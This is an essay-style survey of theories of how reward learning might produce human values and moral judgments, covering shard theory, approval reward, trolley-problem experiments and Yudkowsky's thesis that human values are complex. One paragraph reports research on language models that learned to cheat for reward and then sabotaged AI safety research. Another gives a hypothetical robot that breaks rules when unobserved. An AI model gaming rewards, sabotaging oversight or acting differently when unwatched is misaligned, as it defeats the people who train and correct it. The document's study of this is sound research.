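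This makes it easier to understand how people can decide how much to value a rule in new situations. American law once gave landowners all the space above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala thinks the change seemed acceptable because it took little from landowners and allowed a new form of travel. A list of preferences about land, without the reasons for them, could not have supported that judgment.

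But Sotala doesn't explain why the concept of a father should keep its value and the concept of a bus should not. He concedes that his framework is too unspecific to make new predictions, and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own considered wishes. The framework also has a problem in principle, because a learned value that stays high after the reward has stopped is a wrong estimate of reward.

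Sotala's account of emotions could resolve the last difficulty. Emotions depend on appraisals, or judgments about what a situation means, and he treats emotions as a source of reward. Maria is glad when she judges that her father is comfortable, and this gladness can renew the value of the concept without any soup or conversation. The estimate is then correct, because the reward hasn't stopped. Ordinary rewards would have started her concern, and her emotions would sustain it. This is plausible for someone who still feels something at each visit, but it doesn't explain someone who feels nothing and visits anyway.

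### Shards

In 2022 Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward strengthens whatever processes in the learner led to it, without necessarily giving the learner the aim of getting more. He thought many of his colleagues had misunderstood reinforcement learning by assuming that a learner trained with reward would come to want reward. His claim conflicts less with Dewey's than it seems to. Reward is AIXI's goal, but in many learning programs, the program's existing dispositions select the act, and the reward adjusts those dispositions afterwards.

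Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into shard theory. Its name, like "godshatter", suggests broken pieces, but the theory is about learning rather than evolution. A shard is a set of tendencies that past rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate. In their example, a baby tastes juice, and the sugar triggers a reward that strengthens whatever the baby did just before, such as reaching for the carton. Over time the child acquires a shard that steers her towards juice when it is nearby and later helps her plan to get it. She has learned to want juice, possibly without ever thinking about reward.

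Shard theory fits Yudkowsky's refusal of the pills well. He accepts that they would be more rewarding than science, but a reward he never receives can't change his dispositions, which favour real discoveries. The theory also implies that Maria's concern for her father should depend on her surroundings. She will think of him when she passes his photograph, but may forget him for weeks in a city where nothing reminds her of him.

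Critics object that a learner which understood reward and aimed at it would earn at least as much as a bundle of shards in every situation, so enough training should eventually produce a reward-seeking learner. Shard theorists answer that training can only strengthen what a learner actually does. The learner has to start aiming at reward before that aim can be rewarded, and a person with other concerns may deliberately prevent this, for instance by staying away from heroin. This defence is stronger for people, who can avoid most temptations, than for a program that tries nearly everything over millions of trials. Turner's argument shows that a learner need not end up wanting reward, but it doesn't rule out that some will.

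Experiments on trained AI systems support the weaker claim. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models that learned to cheat for reward in programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging research on AI safety. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated nearly always, but the other misbehaviour fell by at least three quarters. Both groups learned the same rewarded behaviour but acquired different general tendencies. Language models learn from human writing before anyone rewards them, so the result may not carry over to infants.

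### The imagined approval of others

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might work, finds shard theory unsatisfying as an explanation of why people are not ruthless. He thinks the reason is an unusual part of the brain's reward function, which he calls approval reward and which exists alongside rewards for eating when hungry and penalties for pain. When Maria and her father are paying attention to each other, his pleasure feels good to her and his displeasure feels bad. The same reward then occurs when he is absent and she only imagines what he would think.

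On this account, Maria keeps visiting because she imagines how her father, or a friend she admires, would regard a daughter who stayed away. She also takes pride in going, even though nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks an ordinary reward would not have this effect. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever he saw a robot following the rules, the robot would learn to want him to see it follow them, and it would break them when he wasn't looking. The shard theorists think almost any reward can leave a learner caring about things in the world, whereas Byrnes thinks human decency requires a special kind of reward.

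In *Value Internalization*'s simulations, learners that had built an internal model of other agents' approval kept up the approved behaviour after the approval stopped, while learners without such a model gradually unlearned it.

One weakness is that approval reward can explain too much. Byrnes applies it even to saving up for a car, which he thinks feels good from the start because the saver would impress people she admires. Simple foresight seems to explain saving equally well, and if approval can account for every case of self-control, observing self-control can't confirm the theory. Byrnes can answer that, on his theory, people with very little approval reward should lack pride and guilt and follow rules only when it suits them, which is roughly how he describes sociopaths. He also traces the pursuit of dominance to a separate drive, so a sociopath may still want to dominate others without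 caring whether they admire him. This prediction is hard to test because a sociopath can also seek admiration when it is useful. The brain circuit that Byrnes thinks produces approval reward is also still a hypothesis.

Approval reward could also make Maria's concern look like vanity. Adam Smith had an answer to this in 1759, when he wrote that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. If Maria wanted only approval, lying convincingly about visiting would serve her as well as visiting.

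### The same rewards, different values

Even a complete record of Maria's rewards would not reveal what she cares about. In her childhood, she saw her father smile and believed he was happy at the same times, and rewards of 1 followed. Suppose that her estimate of the reward is

estimate = a × (she believes he is happy) + b × (she sees him smile)

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. When both are true, a prediction error changes a and b by the same amount. The estimate approaches 1, so a + b approaches 1, but the difference between a and b stays whatever it was at the start.

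If Maria began with a at 0.3 and b at 0, perhaps because she was inclined to think about other people's feelings, she ends with a at 0.65 and b at 0.35. Her brother began with a at 0 and b at 0.3, so he ends with a at 0.35 and b at 0.65. They received the same rewards and would have behaved alike throughout childhood. Then they find out that their father hates the restaurant and has been smiling out of politeness. The smile is now worth 0.35 to her and 0.65 to him, so she is more likely to suggest going somewhere else.

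Yudkowsky's critics can use this against the last step of his objection. An ideal planner would treat water, novelty and a father's company as means to its goal, but a limited learner can come to value all three for their own sake. The planner's failure to acquire human values is therefore little evidence that reward didn't produce them in people.

Reward theorists can't infer that a value is about reward just because reward produced it. They can't even infer which of several things it is about if those things always occurred together while the person was learning. To explain why Maria and her brother differ, they would also have to consider what each noticed as a child and what each was inclined to care about before receiving any reward.

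## Moral judgment as reward learning

Reward can attach value to kinds of act, such as lying or pushing someone. The psychologists Cushman (2013) and Crockett (2013, *Models of morality*) proposed that many moral intuitions arise this way. In their view, people judge an act partly by a stored value for acts of that kind, learned from how such acts turned out before, and partly by working out what the act would lead to now. A moral dilemma is a case in which the two methods give different answers.

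If this is right, reward produced at least some of the intuitions that seem hardest to reduce to a single quantity, though those intuitions could still be about something other than reward.

### Values for acts and values for outcomes

Suppose Maria's father asks her how his soup is, and she finds it awful. She puts a value on an act when she feels that lying is wrong, and on an outcome when she expects the truth to spoil his evening.

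A system that stores a value for each act can adjust it with the update rule for learned values. If a child's pushes keep leading to crying and scolding, the value of pushing falls below zero, and the child holds back without thinking about whether anyone will cry. Because the system stores only this value, it has no record of why pushing is bad and can't recognise when a push would do good.

Theorists call this model-free learning. Model-based learning instead searches an internal model of the world for the action with the best consequences, but this takes very long when there are many options. Cushman notes that people can calculate which of a few mortgages is best but can hardly do the same for houses, which differ in countless ways.

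Rats seem to have both systems. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it wants no more, and put it back with the lever. In some conditions the rat stops pressing, but in others it keeps going, as it would if it had stored a value for pressing and no longer considered the food.

Cushman thinks both sides of a moral conflict need emotion and reason, so the conflict can't be between the two, as earlier psychologists, most prominently Joshua Greene, had described it. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't motivate people unless they care about lives, and the brain has to tell two kinds of harm apart to have a gut reaction to only one of them. Cushman still accepts Greene's evidence that two processes compete. For example, people take longer to approve of sacrificing one person to save several when they are also doing another mental task, and people with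 damage to a part of the frontal lobe that brings feelings into decisions approve of it more often.

### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. A large majority of people would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, but only a small minority would in the footbridge case. Refusing to push is the typical deontological judgment, one that follows rules about acts, while a utilitarian would push.

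A model of the consequences supports acting in both the switch and footbridge cases, since one death is better than five. The stored values of the two actions differ because most people have pushed someone, or have seen it happen in a playground or a film, and it usually ended badly, while flipping a switch seldom hurts anyone. The two systems therefore conflict only in the footbridge case, which explains why it feels like a dilemma.

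The explanation makes a prediction that older ones don't. If people judge an act by how acts of that type have turned out, pushing the man with your hands should seem worse than pushing him with your buttocks, even if the contact and the force are the same.

Crockett adds a third system, which she calls Pavlovian. It consists of fixed reflexes, such as freezing when something terrible seems about to happen. Each system votes, and the brain adds the votes up. Suppose that for both pushing the man and dropping him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch, the model of consequences gives +2. The stored value is −1.5 for pushing and 0 for flipping a switch, and the reflex gives −1.5 for pushing and −1 for the trapdoor, because screams and gore are easier to foresee when you touch the victim. These numbers are made up. The totals are

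pushing: 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1

trapdoor: 2 + 0 − 1 = 1

The standard formula 1/(1 + e^−V) converts a total V into the probability of acting, which is 27 per cent for pushing and 73 per cent for the trapdoor. People do approve of using the trapdoor more often than of pushing, although the outcomes are identical.

### Means, side effects and omissions

People judge it worse to drop a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path than to divert the trolley onto a side track where it hits him, even though both kill one man at the flip of a switch. In the trapdoor case the man's body stops the trolley, so his death is a means of saving the five, whereas on the side track it is a side effect. Cushman reports that this distinction accounts for about half of the difference in how people judge the footbridge and switch cases.

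He explains it by extending reward learning to acts of thought. Someone making a sandwich has to adopt the subgoal of getting cheese, and a brain can store a value for adopting a subgoal just as it can for moving a hand. Using the trapdoor, unlike diverting a trolley, requires the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually led to distress and reprimands.

Crockett's explanation relies on how people search a model of consequences. When the search meets something horrible, a reflex cuts it short, so that everything beyond that point counts for less. Let saving five be worth 5 and killing one −1, and suppose that the reflex reduces the weight of whatever it cuts off to 0.2. On the side track, the death lies on a separate branch from the rescue:

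side track: 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8

trapdoor: 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8

In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death, so the reflex discounts both. Without the reflex, each total would be 4.

Neither explanation is quite convincing. Cushman's requires people to have learned that deliberate harm turns out worse than harm they cause as a side effect, but adults scold children for careless harm too. Crockett's doesn't depend on people having learned this, but with the same numbers, killing three people on the side track would score 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.4, barely less than killing one. Anyone with a reflex that strong would hardly care how many people were there.

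Cushman also applies the theory to omissions. Most people think it is worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote. The brain circuits that learn from reward mainly promote or suppress acts, so if an act keeps leading to punishment, the brain stores a negative value for doing it rather than a positive value for not doing it. Letting someone die therefore triggers no stored negative value, and people have to think to condemn it. In a brain-imaging study, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly showed more activity in regions linked to deliberate control, but the study found no such relation for harmful acts.

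### Philosophers on learned intuitions

In Cushman's theory, an intuition based on a stored value does not reflect the details of the case at hand. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks many intuitions are much better informed. He argues that emotions are part of a flexible learning system that builds a model of situations and people and uses it to predict what will happen, mostly without our noticing. Someone who recoils from pushing a stranger off the footbridge may rightly sense that a person willing to do it would be a dangerous neighbour, even if she can't put this into words.

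An unconscious forecast, unlike a stored value, should change as soon as the person understands that the facts have changed. Crockett's version falls between the two, because the system that models consequences can retrain the stored values by simulating acts and their results.

Julia Haas, also a philosopher, gives reward learning an even larger role. In her view, the mind assigns value to nearly everything it deals with, including what it attends to and remembers, and it can learn to value moral norms such as fairness in the same way. Her view has some support from neuroscience. Greene and Young (2020) find that none of the neural systems so far known to shape moral thinking appears to be specific to morality, and they give a central role to systems that represent the value of acts and outcomes. But if reward signals occur in every kind of thinking, finding them in moral thinking does little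 to explain where a particular moral belief came from.

In *From computational ethics to morality*, Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023) treat a person as a reinforcement learner with bounded rewards in a world with finitely many situations and acts. One theorem guarantees that some rule of conduct earns such a learner the most reward, and another that the learner will find it by trial and error. They call this rule an objective ethic. The theorems hold for any reward function, however, so a torturer rewarded by his victims' screams has an objective ethic too. They accept that individuals and cultures may have different reward functions, and suggest human survival as a common one, but the theorems don't favour that choice. The theorem about trial and error also requires the learner to try every act in every situation infinitely often, whereas most people learn that murder is wrong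 without killing anyone.

### Shooting someone with a fake gun

If people store values for acts, they should dislike acts that usually cause harm even when they know that no harm will follow. Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder*, recruited 108 people to test this. Some had to hit an experimenter's false leg with a hammer, smash a rubber hand with a rock, draw a rubber knife across his throat, fire a disabled gun in his face and smack a realistic baby doll against a table. Others watched someone else do these things, and a third group performed harmless acts with similar movements, such as cutting a cardboard loaf. The researchers measured how much resistance the blood vessels offered to the flow of blood, which rises when people feel threatened. The average increases over a resting level were as follows:

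| Group | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

Imagining a victim's pain can't easily explain the results, since those who watched could imagine it just as well. Yet performers and watchers reported equally bad moods, so any extra aversion the performers felt did not show up in their reported moods. The researchers also excluded the physical measurements of 33 people, mostly because of faulty equipment and errors.

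The link with moral judgment is weaker. Participants whose blood vessels reacted more were less willing to accept harming one person to save several (r = −0.32, in 71 people). But the correlation was strongest among those who had only watched, and in an earlier study by the same researchers it also appeared when mental arithmetic caused the stress. The results may just show that people who are easily stressed reject violence. Performing pretend violence also did not affect participants' later moral judgments.

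Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) separated the two aversions better with a questionnaire. They asked people how upset they would be by acts with no harmful outcome, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by harmful outcomes they didn't cause, such as seeing a footballer break his leg. Dislike of the acts strongly predicted deontological judgments in dilemmas, even when people answered the questionnaires two years apart. Dislike of the outcomes predicted these judgments weakly at best, although it was associated with concern for others.

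### Electric shocks for oneself and for strangers

In 2014 Crockett and colleagues measured how much people would pay to avoid hurting a stranger. They put 160 people into pairs, and one member of each pair chose repeatedly between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The chooser always kept the money, but the shocks went sometimes to the chooser and sometimes to the stranger. On average, choosers gave up about 20 pence per shock to spare themselves and about 40 pence per shock to spare the stranger.

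These choices show that people care about a stranger's pain, but someone could make them by calculation alone. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) tested which system people use by giving them a task in which the two systems lead to different choices. On each round, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual coloured zone 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's zone 30 per cent of the time. The participant then made another choice in that zone and found out whether it brought a shock.

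Suppose you choose the left picture, which usually leads to the blue zone. This time it takes you to the yellow zone, where you cause a shock. If you learn only the value of each act, you will avoid the left picture next time. But with a model of the task, you will choose it again, because it is still more likely to keep you out of the yellow zone.

The final analysis covered 9,792 choices by 36 participants, some about shocks to themselves and some about shocks to a stranger. Participants used both systems, averaging 0.55 for themselves and 0.45 for the stranger on a scale from 0 (only stored values) to 1 (only planning). The difference was moderate and arose because they were more likely to switch pictures after shocking the stranger than after shocking themselves, whether or not the picture was the cause.

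People who used stored values more when learning to avoid harming others also objected more to harming some people as a means of helping others (r = 0.37). This fits the theory, but the correlation is exploratory and comes from only 36 people. Another finding from the study fits less well. When participants rated the wrongness of 23 harmful acts, those who relied more on stored values paid more attention to how much suffering an act caused. If stored values produce deontological judgments, these participants should instead have paid more attention to how unpleasant the act would be to perform.

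The balance may also change when an act has two kinds of result. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023), participants had to learn which choices brought money for themselves and which brought shocks for someone else. A model that tracked expected money and shocks separately described their choices better than one that combined past results into one value. Suppose an option brings £2 and a shock that the participant minds as much as losing £1.50. The combined value is only £0.50. If the shocks then stop, a learner who tracked the two separately knows at once that the option is worth £2, while a learner with only the combined value has to find out by trying it. People seem to remember more about why an act was good or bad than a purely model-free learner would.

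### Learning from how a decision turned out

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, ask whether people also learn which method of moral thinking to trust. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants faced 13 dilemmas based on real events, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In each dilemma, a moral rule favoured one option and a rough weighing of costs and benefits favoured the other. After every decision, participants read what happened next. For half of them, the cost–benefit option always turned out well and the rule-based option always turned out badly. For the rest, the outcomes were reversed.

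In the first experiment, the share of participants who chose by costs and benefits rose from 52 to 68 per cent when such choices turned out well, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent when they turned out badly. What participants learned also affected their general opinions about sacrificing some people for others. In the second experiment, participants also divided £200 between a charity that promotes infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional research. Those for whom choosing by costs and benefits had turned out well gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 among the others. In the fourth experiment, the effects on opinions and donations lasted about two hours and appeared in what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers, at least among participants who had learned about methods of deciding, not just particular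 acts.

Participants mostly did not learn by the simple mechanism in Cushman's theory. Models in which people estimated each choice's chance of success fitted much better than models in which they stored a single value. The experience also had no measurable effect on how much people disliked pretend harmful acts, though new stored values should have affected that dislike. The experience changed what participants chose more reliably than what they called morally right.

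When cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, between 86 and 93 per cent of participants in the last three experiments seemed to learn about the method. When rules succeeded, only 28 to 42 per cent did, and most of the others seemed to learn whether it was better to act or to do nothing. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because there is one way of counting costs and benefits but many moral rules, so success with one rule, such as "tell the truth", is little evidence for another, such as "do not kill".

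Since at most about 5 per cent of participants showed no learning, the researchers propose that everyone might be a consequentialist learner, even people who insist on rules. The evidence doesn't go that far, because participants may have changed their beliefs about how to achieve their goals without changing the goals themselves. Someone whose forecasts repeatedly fail has reason to trust them less, whatever she ultimately values. The reward in these experiments was also the participant's own judgment of how right her decision had been. A person must already care about something, such as whether tax evaders go to prison, before a story's ending can reward or punish her. Earlier rewards may have taught her to care about it, but the experiments don't test that.

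### From dislike to condemnation

The main objection in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) is that being averse to an act isn't the same as thinking it wrong. A woman who has often been bitten by dogs may be averse to petting one, and a nurse may hate giving injections to children, but neither thinks the act immoral. A stored value is just a number, which doesn't show whether an aversion is moral.

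*Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* (Miller and Cushman, 2013) proposes a way to close the gap. It traces the condemnation of other people's harmful acts partly to our own aversion to performing them. On this account, people imagine doing what the other person did, and condemn it if they recoil. This could explain why the stage-knife questions predict judgments about strangers. It doesn't explain why the woman who fears dogs has no objection when others stroke them. She would need to distinguish morally relevant dislikes from other dislikes, and a theory of stored values doesn't explain how she would do that.

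Ayars also points out that hardly anyone has tested the theory's central predictions, including the one about typical and untypical ways of pushing people. If stored values produce moral judgments, people with different reward histories should judge differently, all else being equal. Maier and colleagues have since changed people's reward histories and their decisions, but found no measurable change in their stored values.

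Some moral aversions probably don't come from reward. Many people condemn a brother and sister who have sex once, secretly and with contraception, even after accepting that nobody was harmed. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding. The condemnation seems to come from a stored value for the act, with reasons added afterwards by a system that evaluates consequences. But Cushman accepts that natural selection gave people part of this aversion, through a mechanism that treats those who grew up together as siblings. So even a moral judgment about an act rather than its outcome need not come from reward learning.

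### Grammar and rules

For most people, putting powder in a drink has never led to anything bad, yet they think it is wrong to poison one person to save five. If stored values explain this judgment, the value must be attached to "poisoning a person" rather than to the hand movement. As Ayars notes, Cushman's theory therefore needs values for abstractly described acts. Some process has to sort acts into these categories before reward can attach values to them.

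The legal scholar John Mikhail proposes that people do this sorting with a moral grammar. It unconsciously breaks a story down into acts, means, ends and side effects and applies principles to the result, much as speakers apply rules of grammar that they couldn't state. He thinks that part of it is innate, because children draw distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them. Crockett accepts that moral grammar describes how people turn a story into acts and outcomes, but objects that it doesn't plausibly explain how the brain assigns values to these and combines them into a verdict. Both theories could therefore be largely right, with moral grammar supplying the categories and reward setting their values.

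Shaun Nichols, a philosopher, thinks that people can learn the principles themselves from a few examples, by ordinary statistical inference. Suppose that a child wonders whether a rule forbids only causing a certain kind of harm or also letting it happen. Say that there are 10 typical ways of causing it and 30 of letting it happen. If the rule forbids only causing harm, a random example of a violation will be any particular one of those 10 with a probability of 1/10. If the rule forbids both, the probability is 1/40. After the child has come across three violations, all of them cases of causing harm, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

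(1/10)³ ÷ (1/40)³ = 4³ = 64 to 1

If the two rules seemed equally likely at the start, the child should now be more than 98 per cent sure of the narrow one. This explains why people distinguish between doing and allowing. The explanation doesn't require the distinction to be innate or the child to have been punished for anything, because a child can learn the rule from what adults say about strangers.

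Nichols's account does not explain why the child should care about following the rule, so reward, perhaps in the form of approval, may still be needed. Cushman admits that people often apply explicit rules by careful thought, which his theory associates with weighing outcomes. He similarly suggests a role for reward, which may teach people when to bring a rule to mind, though this would explain only the rule's use and not its content.

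### What if everyone did that?

Some judgments seem to depend on neither an act's history nor its consequences. In a case Sydney Levine and colleagues described in 2020, someone who fishes in a lake considers using a new kind of hook that catches far more fish. The lake will be fine if only a few people use the hook, but the fish will die out if many do. Suppose twenty people fish there and the lake can support five of the new hooks. A man who is the only one to use the hook does no damage, whether the other nineteen don't want one or want one but are holding back. Yet participants found it less acceptable for him to use the hook when many others wanted to.

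A stored value can't explain the difference, since hardly anyone has a history with such hooks and the act is the same in both cases. Nor can a forecast of what this one hook will do. Levine and colleagues conclude that people use universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. A defender of model-based learning could reply that participants feared the man would set an example, but that would be a good explanation only if others were likely to find out and copy him.

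Levine, Cushman and others have since developed a broader theory called resource-rational contractualism, according to which people aim at what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain about it. Real bargaining takes too long, so people use shortcuts such as following rules, comparing outcomes and universalising, choosing among them according to how much thought a case deserves. Stored values for acts would be one low-effort shortcut among several. Reward may help people learn which shortcut works in which cases, as it seemed to do for Maier's participants. But they judge whether a shortcut worked by the standard of agreement, and the theory doesn't derive people's interest in agreement from reward.

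### Prices and taboos

Most of these theories allow that people weigh one consideration against another, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock has shown that people often object to the weighing itself. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

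Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money, and "tragic trade-off" for choosing between two sacred things. Cushman suggests that stored values help to explain sacred values, because the stored value of selling a kidney doesn't depend on how many patients the sale would help. This can explain reluctance, but not absolute refusal. If the brain adds the stored value to the benefit, a large enough benefit outweighs any finite stored value, so someone who would never sell can't be adding the two.

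People's choices are less absolute than their stated views. Hospitals set budgets, and the participants who gave up 40 pence to spare a stranger a shock were trading money against pain, which looks like a taboo trade-off, though a shock is much less serious than a death. Tetlock also found that people accept some taboo trade-offs once someone describes them as tragic ones, for instance by pointing out that the money saved will pay for other patients. So people may be willing to make these trade-offs at some finite price and still think badly of anyone who asks what it is.

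### Soldiers and civilians

In 2022, Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues tested whether people weigh lives against lives consistently. More than 1,700 people judged a series of dilemmas about a war that one country was certain to win. The country could end the war sooner by bombing cities, which would kill more civilians but save soldiers. In one dilemma, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save all of them. Participants could also choose anything in between, at the same rate. The numbers changed from one dilemma to the next.

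Suppose that a participant faced with this dilemma spares 3 million civilians and 1.5 million soldiers. She could have spared 1.5 million civilians and 3.75 million soldiers. In another war, 6 million civilians and 4 million soldiers are at risk, and she spares 1.5 million civilians and 3 million soldiers when she could have spared 3 million civilians and 2 million soldiers. These judgments contradict each other:

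- In the first war, she passed up an option that was even better than her choice in the second, because it spared as many civilians and more soldiers. So she ranks her first choice above her second.
- In the second war, she passed up an option that was even better than her choice in the first. So she ranks her second choice above her first.

Economists have a general test for contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a long chain of choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if someone's choices pass this test, they maximise some utility function. Many of Guzmán's participants chose compromises, and their judgments were far more consistent than random answers.

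The compromises are hard to explain as a simple contest between two systems. If each civilian's death counts −2 and each soldier saved counts 1, then killing one civilian to save 1.5 soldiers has a value of −0.5, and the best choice is not to bomb at all. If a civilian's death counts only −1, the value is +0.5, and the best choice is to bomb until the war ends. With constant weights, stopping halfway is as good as the best extreme only when the value is exactly zero. Adding a fixed stored value against bombing doesn't explain the compromises either, because anyone who had overcome it would have no further reason to hold back. For a compromise to be best, each further death has to count more than the one before, or each further rescue has to count less. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a system for balancing moral values, not just a contest between emotion and reason.

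Their findings are compatible with Tetlock's. Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives are both sacred, so the choice between them is tragic, and people expect whoever makes it to weigh one against the other. The same participants might have refused to say how many civilians one should kill to save a billion pounds, so their consistency in one kind of trade-off isn't evidence that all moral values fit on one scale.

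Even complete consistency would show only that a number fits the judgments. A participant would pass Afriat's test whether she had learned her weights from reward, inherited them, or worked out what soldiers and civilians would agree to. Guzmán and colleagues attribute the consistency to a system that natural selection designed. To show that reward produced the judgments, researchers would have to change what people are rewarded for and find that people's judgments of right and wrong changed with it. So far, such experiments have changed people's decisions more clearly than their judgments.

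## Whether human values are complex or only seem so

Many of Guzmán's participants judged as if they were maximising some utility function. Such a function might take one line to write down or a million, and Yudkowsky's objection depends on how long it is. He measures this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies a thing.

### Three claims about values

In LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, the thesis rests on three claims:

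1. Intrinsic complexity: what people value involves a large number of independent facts, which no single simple rule generates.
2. Incompressibility: attempts to reduce these facts to a simple principle fail, and no simple instruction happens to produce good outcomes either.
3. Fragility: if a small part of the specification is missing, most of the worth goes with it.

If all three are true, a programmer who gives a powerful machine a short goal can't expect the future to have even a fifth of the value it could have had.

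The thesis does not cover an instruction to study people and find out what they value, because a machine following it would get the complicated part from the people it studies. Yudkowsky also excludes a very small program that might simulate one evolutionary history after another until it found a species much like ours, then output that species' values. If such a program worked, human values would be simple by the strict definition. He excludes it because nobody could ever run it and because it would create and discard billions of thinking beings. That is reasonable if the aim is to build a machine, but it weakens the claim, because human values may still have a short program that nobody could or should use.

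To support the first claim, Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, justice, achievement, freedom, security, novelty and a good reputation.

Yudkowsky proposes a test for reductions such as the sceptic's claim that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. The test is whether an agent that cared only about happiness would still choose freedom if it were powerful enough to do anything else instead. An agent that can make only small changes might well give people more freedom, since this tends to make them a little happier. With unlimited power, it would do better to build vast numbers of brains and set each to maximum happiness. Anyone who objects to that future cares about something besides happiness.

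The test is good at exposing weak reductions, but it only works on people who object, and some don't, just as some people would accept the experience machine. It also tests only one proposed reduction at a time. Schmidhuber's reduction to compression fails, but the test can't rule out that everything on the list reduces to something nobody has thought of yet.

The number of values on the list matters less than it seems to. Twenty values with short definitions can take a shorter program to specify than two values. Suppose a person's utility is her joy plus a weight times her freedom, where the weight has a thousand random digits. The weight alone takes more than 3,300 bits to specify, although almost none of its digits will ever affect a choice.

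Much therefore depends on how hard it is to define each item. Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine's first answer is a universe filled with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, its answer becomes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. When the teacher explains that relationships should be real, the teacher must then explain what makes a relationship good. The definition becomes very long if no answer can be worked out from the earlier ones, but Yudkowsky assumes that none can. Whether a real machine would begin to guess correctly after a few dozen answers is an empirical question, and it might.

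### Counting short programs

Yudkowsky's argument for the second claim is that most strings can't be compressed, however clever the method. Suppose that a full specification of human values takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. There are fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less, and each produces at most one string. The share of strings that can be shortened to 990 bytes is therefore less than

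2⁷⁹²¹ ÷ 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ = 1/2⁷⁹

or about one in 600 billion trillion. Yudkowsky gives the figure as fewer than 1 in 1,024. This is true but far too modest, and it would be about right for saving ten bits instead of ten bytes.

The counting argument applies to strings chosen at random, and hardly anything that people write down is random. An ordinary compression program reduces a long English text to less than half its length. The first thousand digits of π look random, yet a short program prints them. The argument therefore applies to human values only if they resemble a series of coin tosses, and anyone who believes that a simple principle explains them denies this. Yudkowsky concedes that no general proof rules out every such principle.

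One of Yudkowsky's defenders has a better argument. Brains hold an enormous amount of information, and natural selection built them from whatever worked, leaving the shards of desire that Yudkowsky calls godshatter. The defender wrote that expecting all this to amount to one simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. This gives us some initial reason to doubt that human values are simple. But natural selection also produces very regular things, such as the spiral of a snail's shell, so this doubt should be much weaker than our doubt that a random string can be compressed.

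### What people would keep on reflection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on LessWrong, accepts that human drives are complicated but asks why human values must be. By values he means roughly what a person would endorse after thinking hard and making her intuitions consistent with one another. Some features of the brain don't survive such reflection. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random without valuing it, and exactly how easily a person becomes addicted to gambling is presumably not part of her values. Someone who already feels that morality should be simple might therefore discard most of her complicated drives and end up with simple values, without being mistaken.

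In the discussion that followed, another participant asked whether Wei Dai would really give up boredom, or his sympathy for other conscious people. Wei Dai answered that he might. He often wished he got bored less easily, and he suspected that his dislike of an easy future came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. He also thought the question put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because people need a reason to turn an intuition into a preference but not to discard it.

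A second answer was that some values make the people who hold them want to keep them. A mother who loves her children will not, on reflection, choose to stop loving them. Someone objected that many false beliefs also make people want to keep them, and that this is no reason to do so. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because evidence can show that a belief is false, but it isn't clear what could show that the mother's love is a mistake.

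Others pointed out that even utilitarianism is long when stated exactly. A utilitarian has to decide what counts as pleasure in a brain or a computer, and whether a machine becomes happier when it stores a larger number in its memory. She must also choose between total and average happiness and find a way to compare infinitely large worlds. Wei Dai replied that if all values are complex, human values are not much more complex than those of a pleasure maximiser. He is right. His point supports Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can safely write a goal into a machine by hand, but it undermines his contrast between complicated human values and the simple goals that theorists give to ideal agents.

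The result of reflection also depends on where it starts. One participant said that he would begin by protecting his values against simplification, whereas Wei Dai would begin by loosening that protection, so they could end up with very different values. This is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky, who relies on people being psychologically alike, than for Wei Dai, who claims only that some people may have simple values. Wei Dai concluded that his opponents could use their own standards to call such a person's plans bad, but could not say she was mistaken about her own values.

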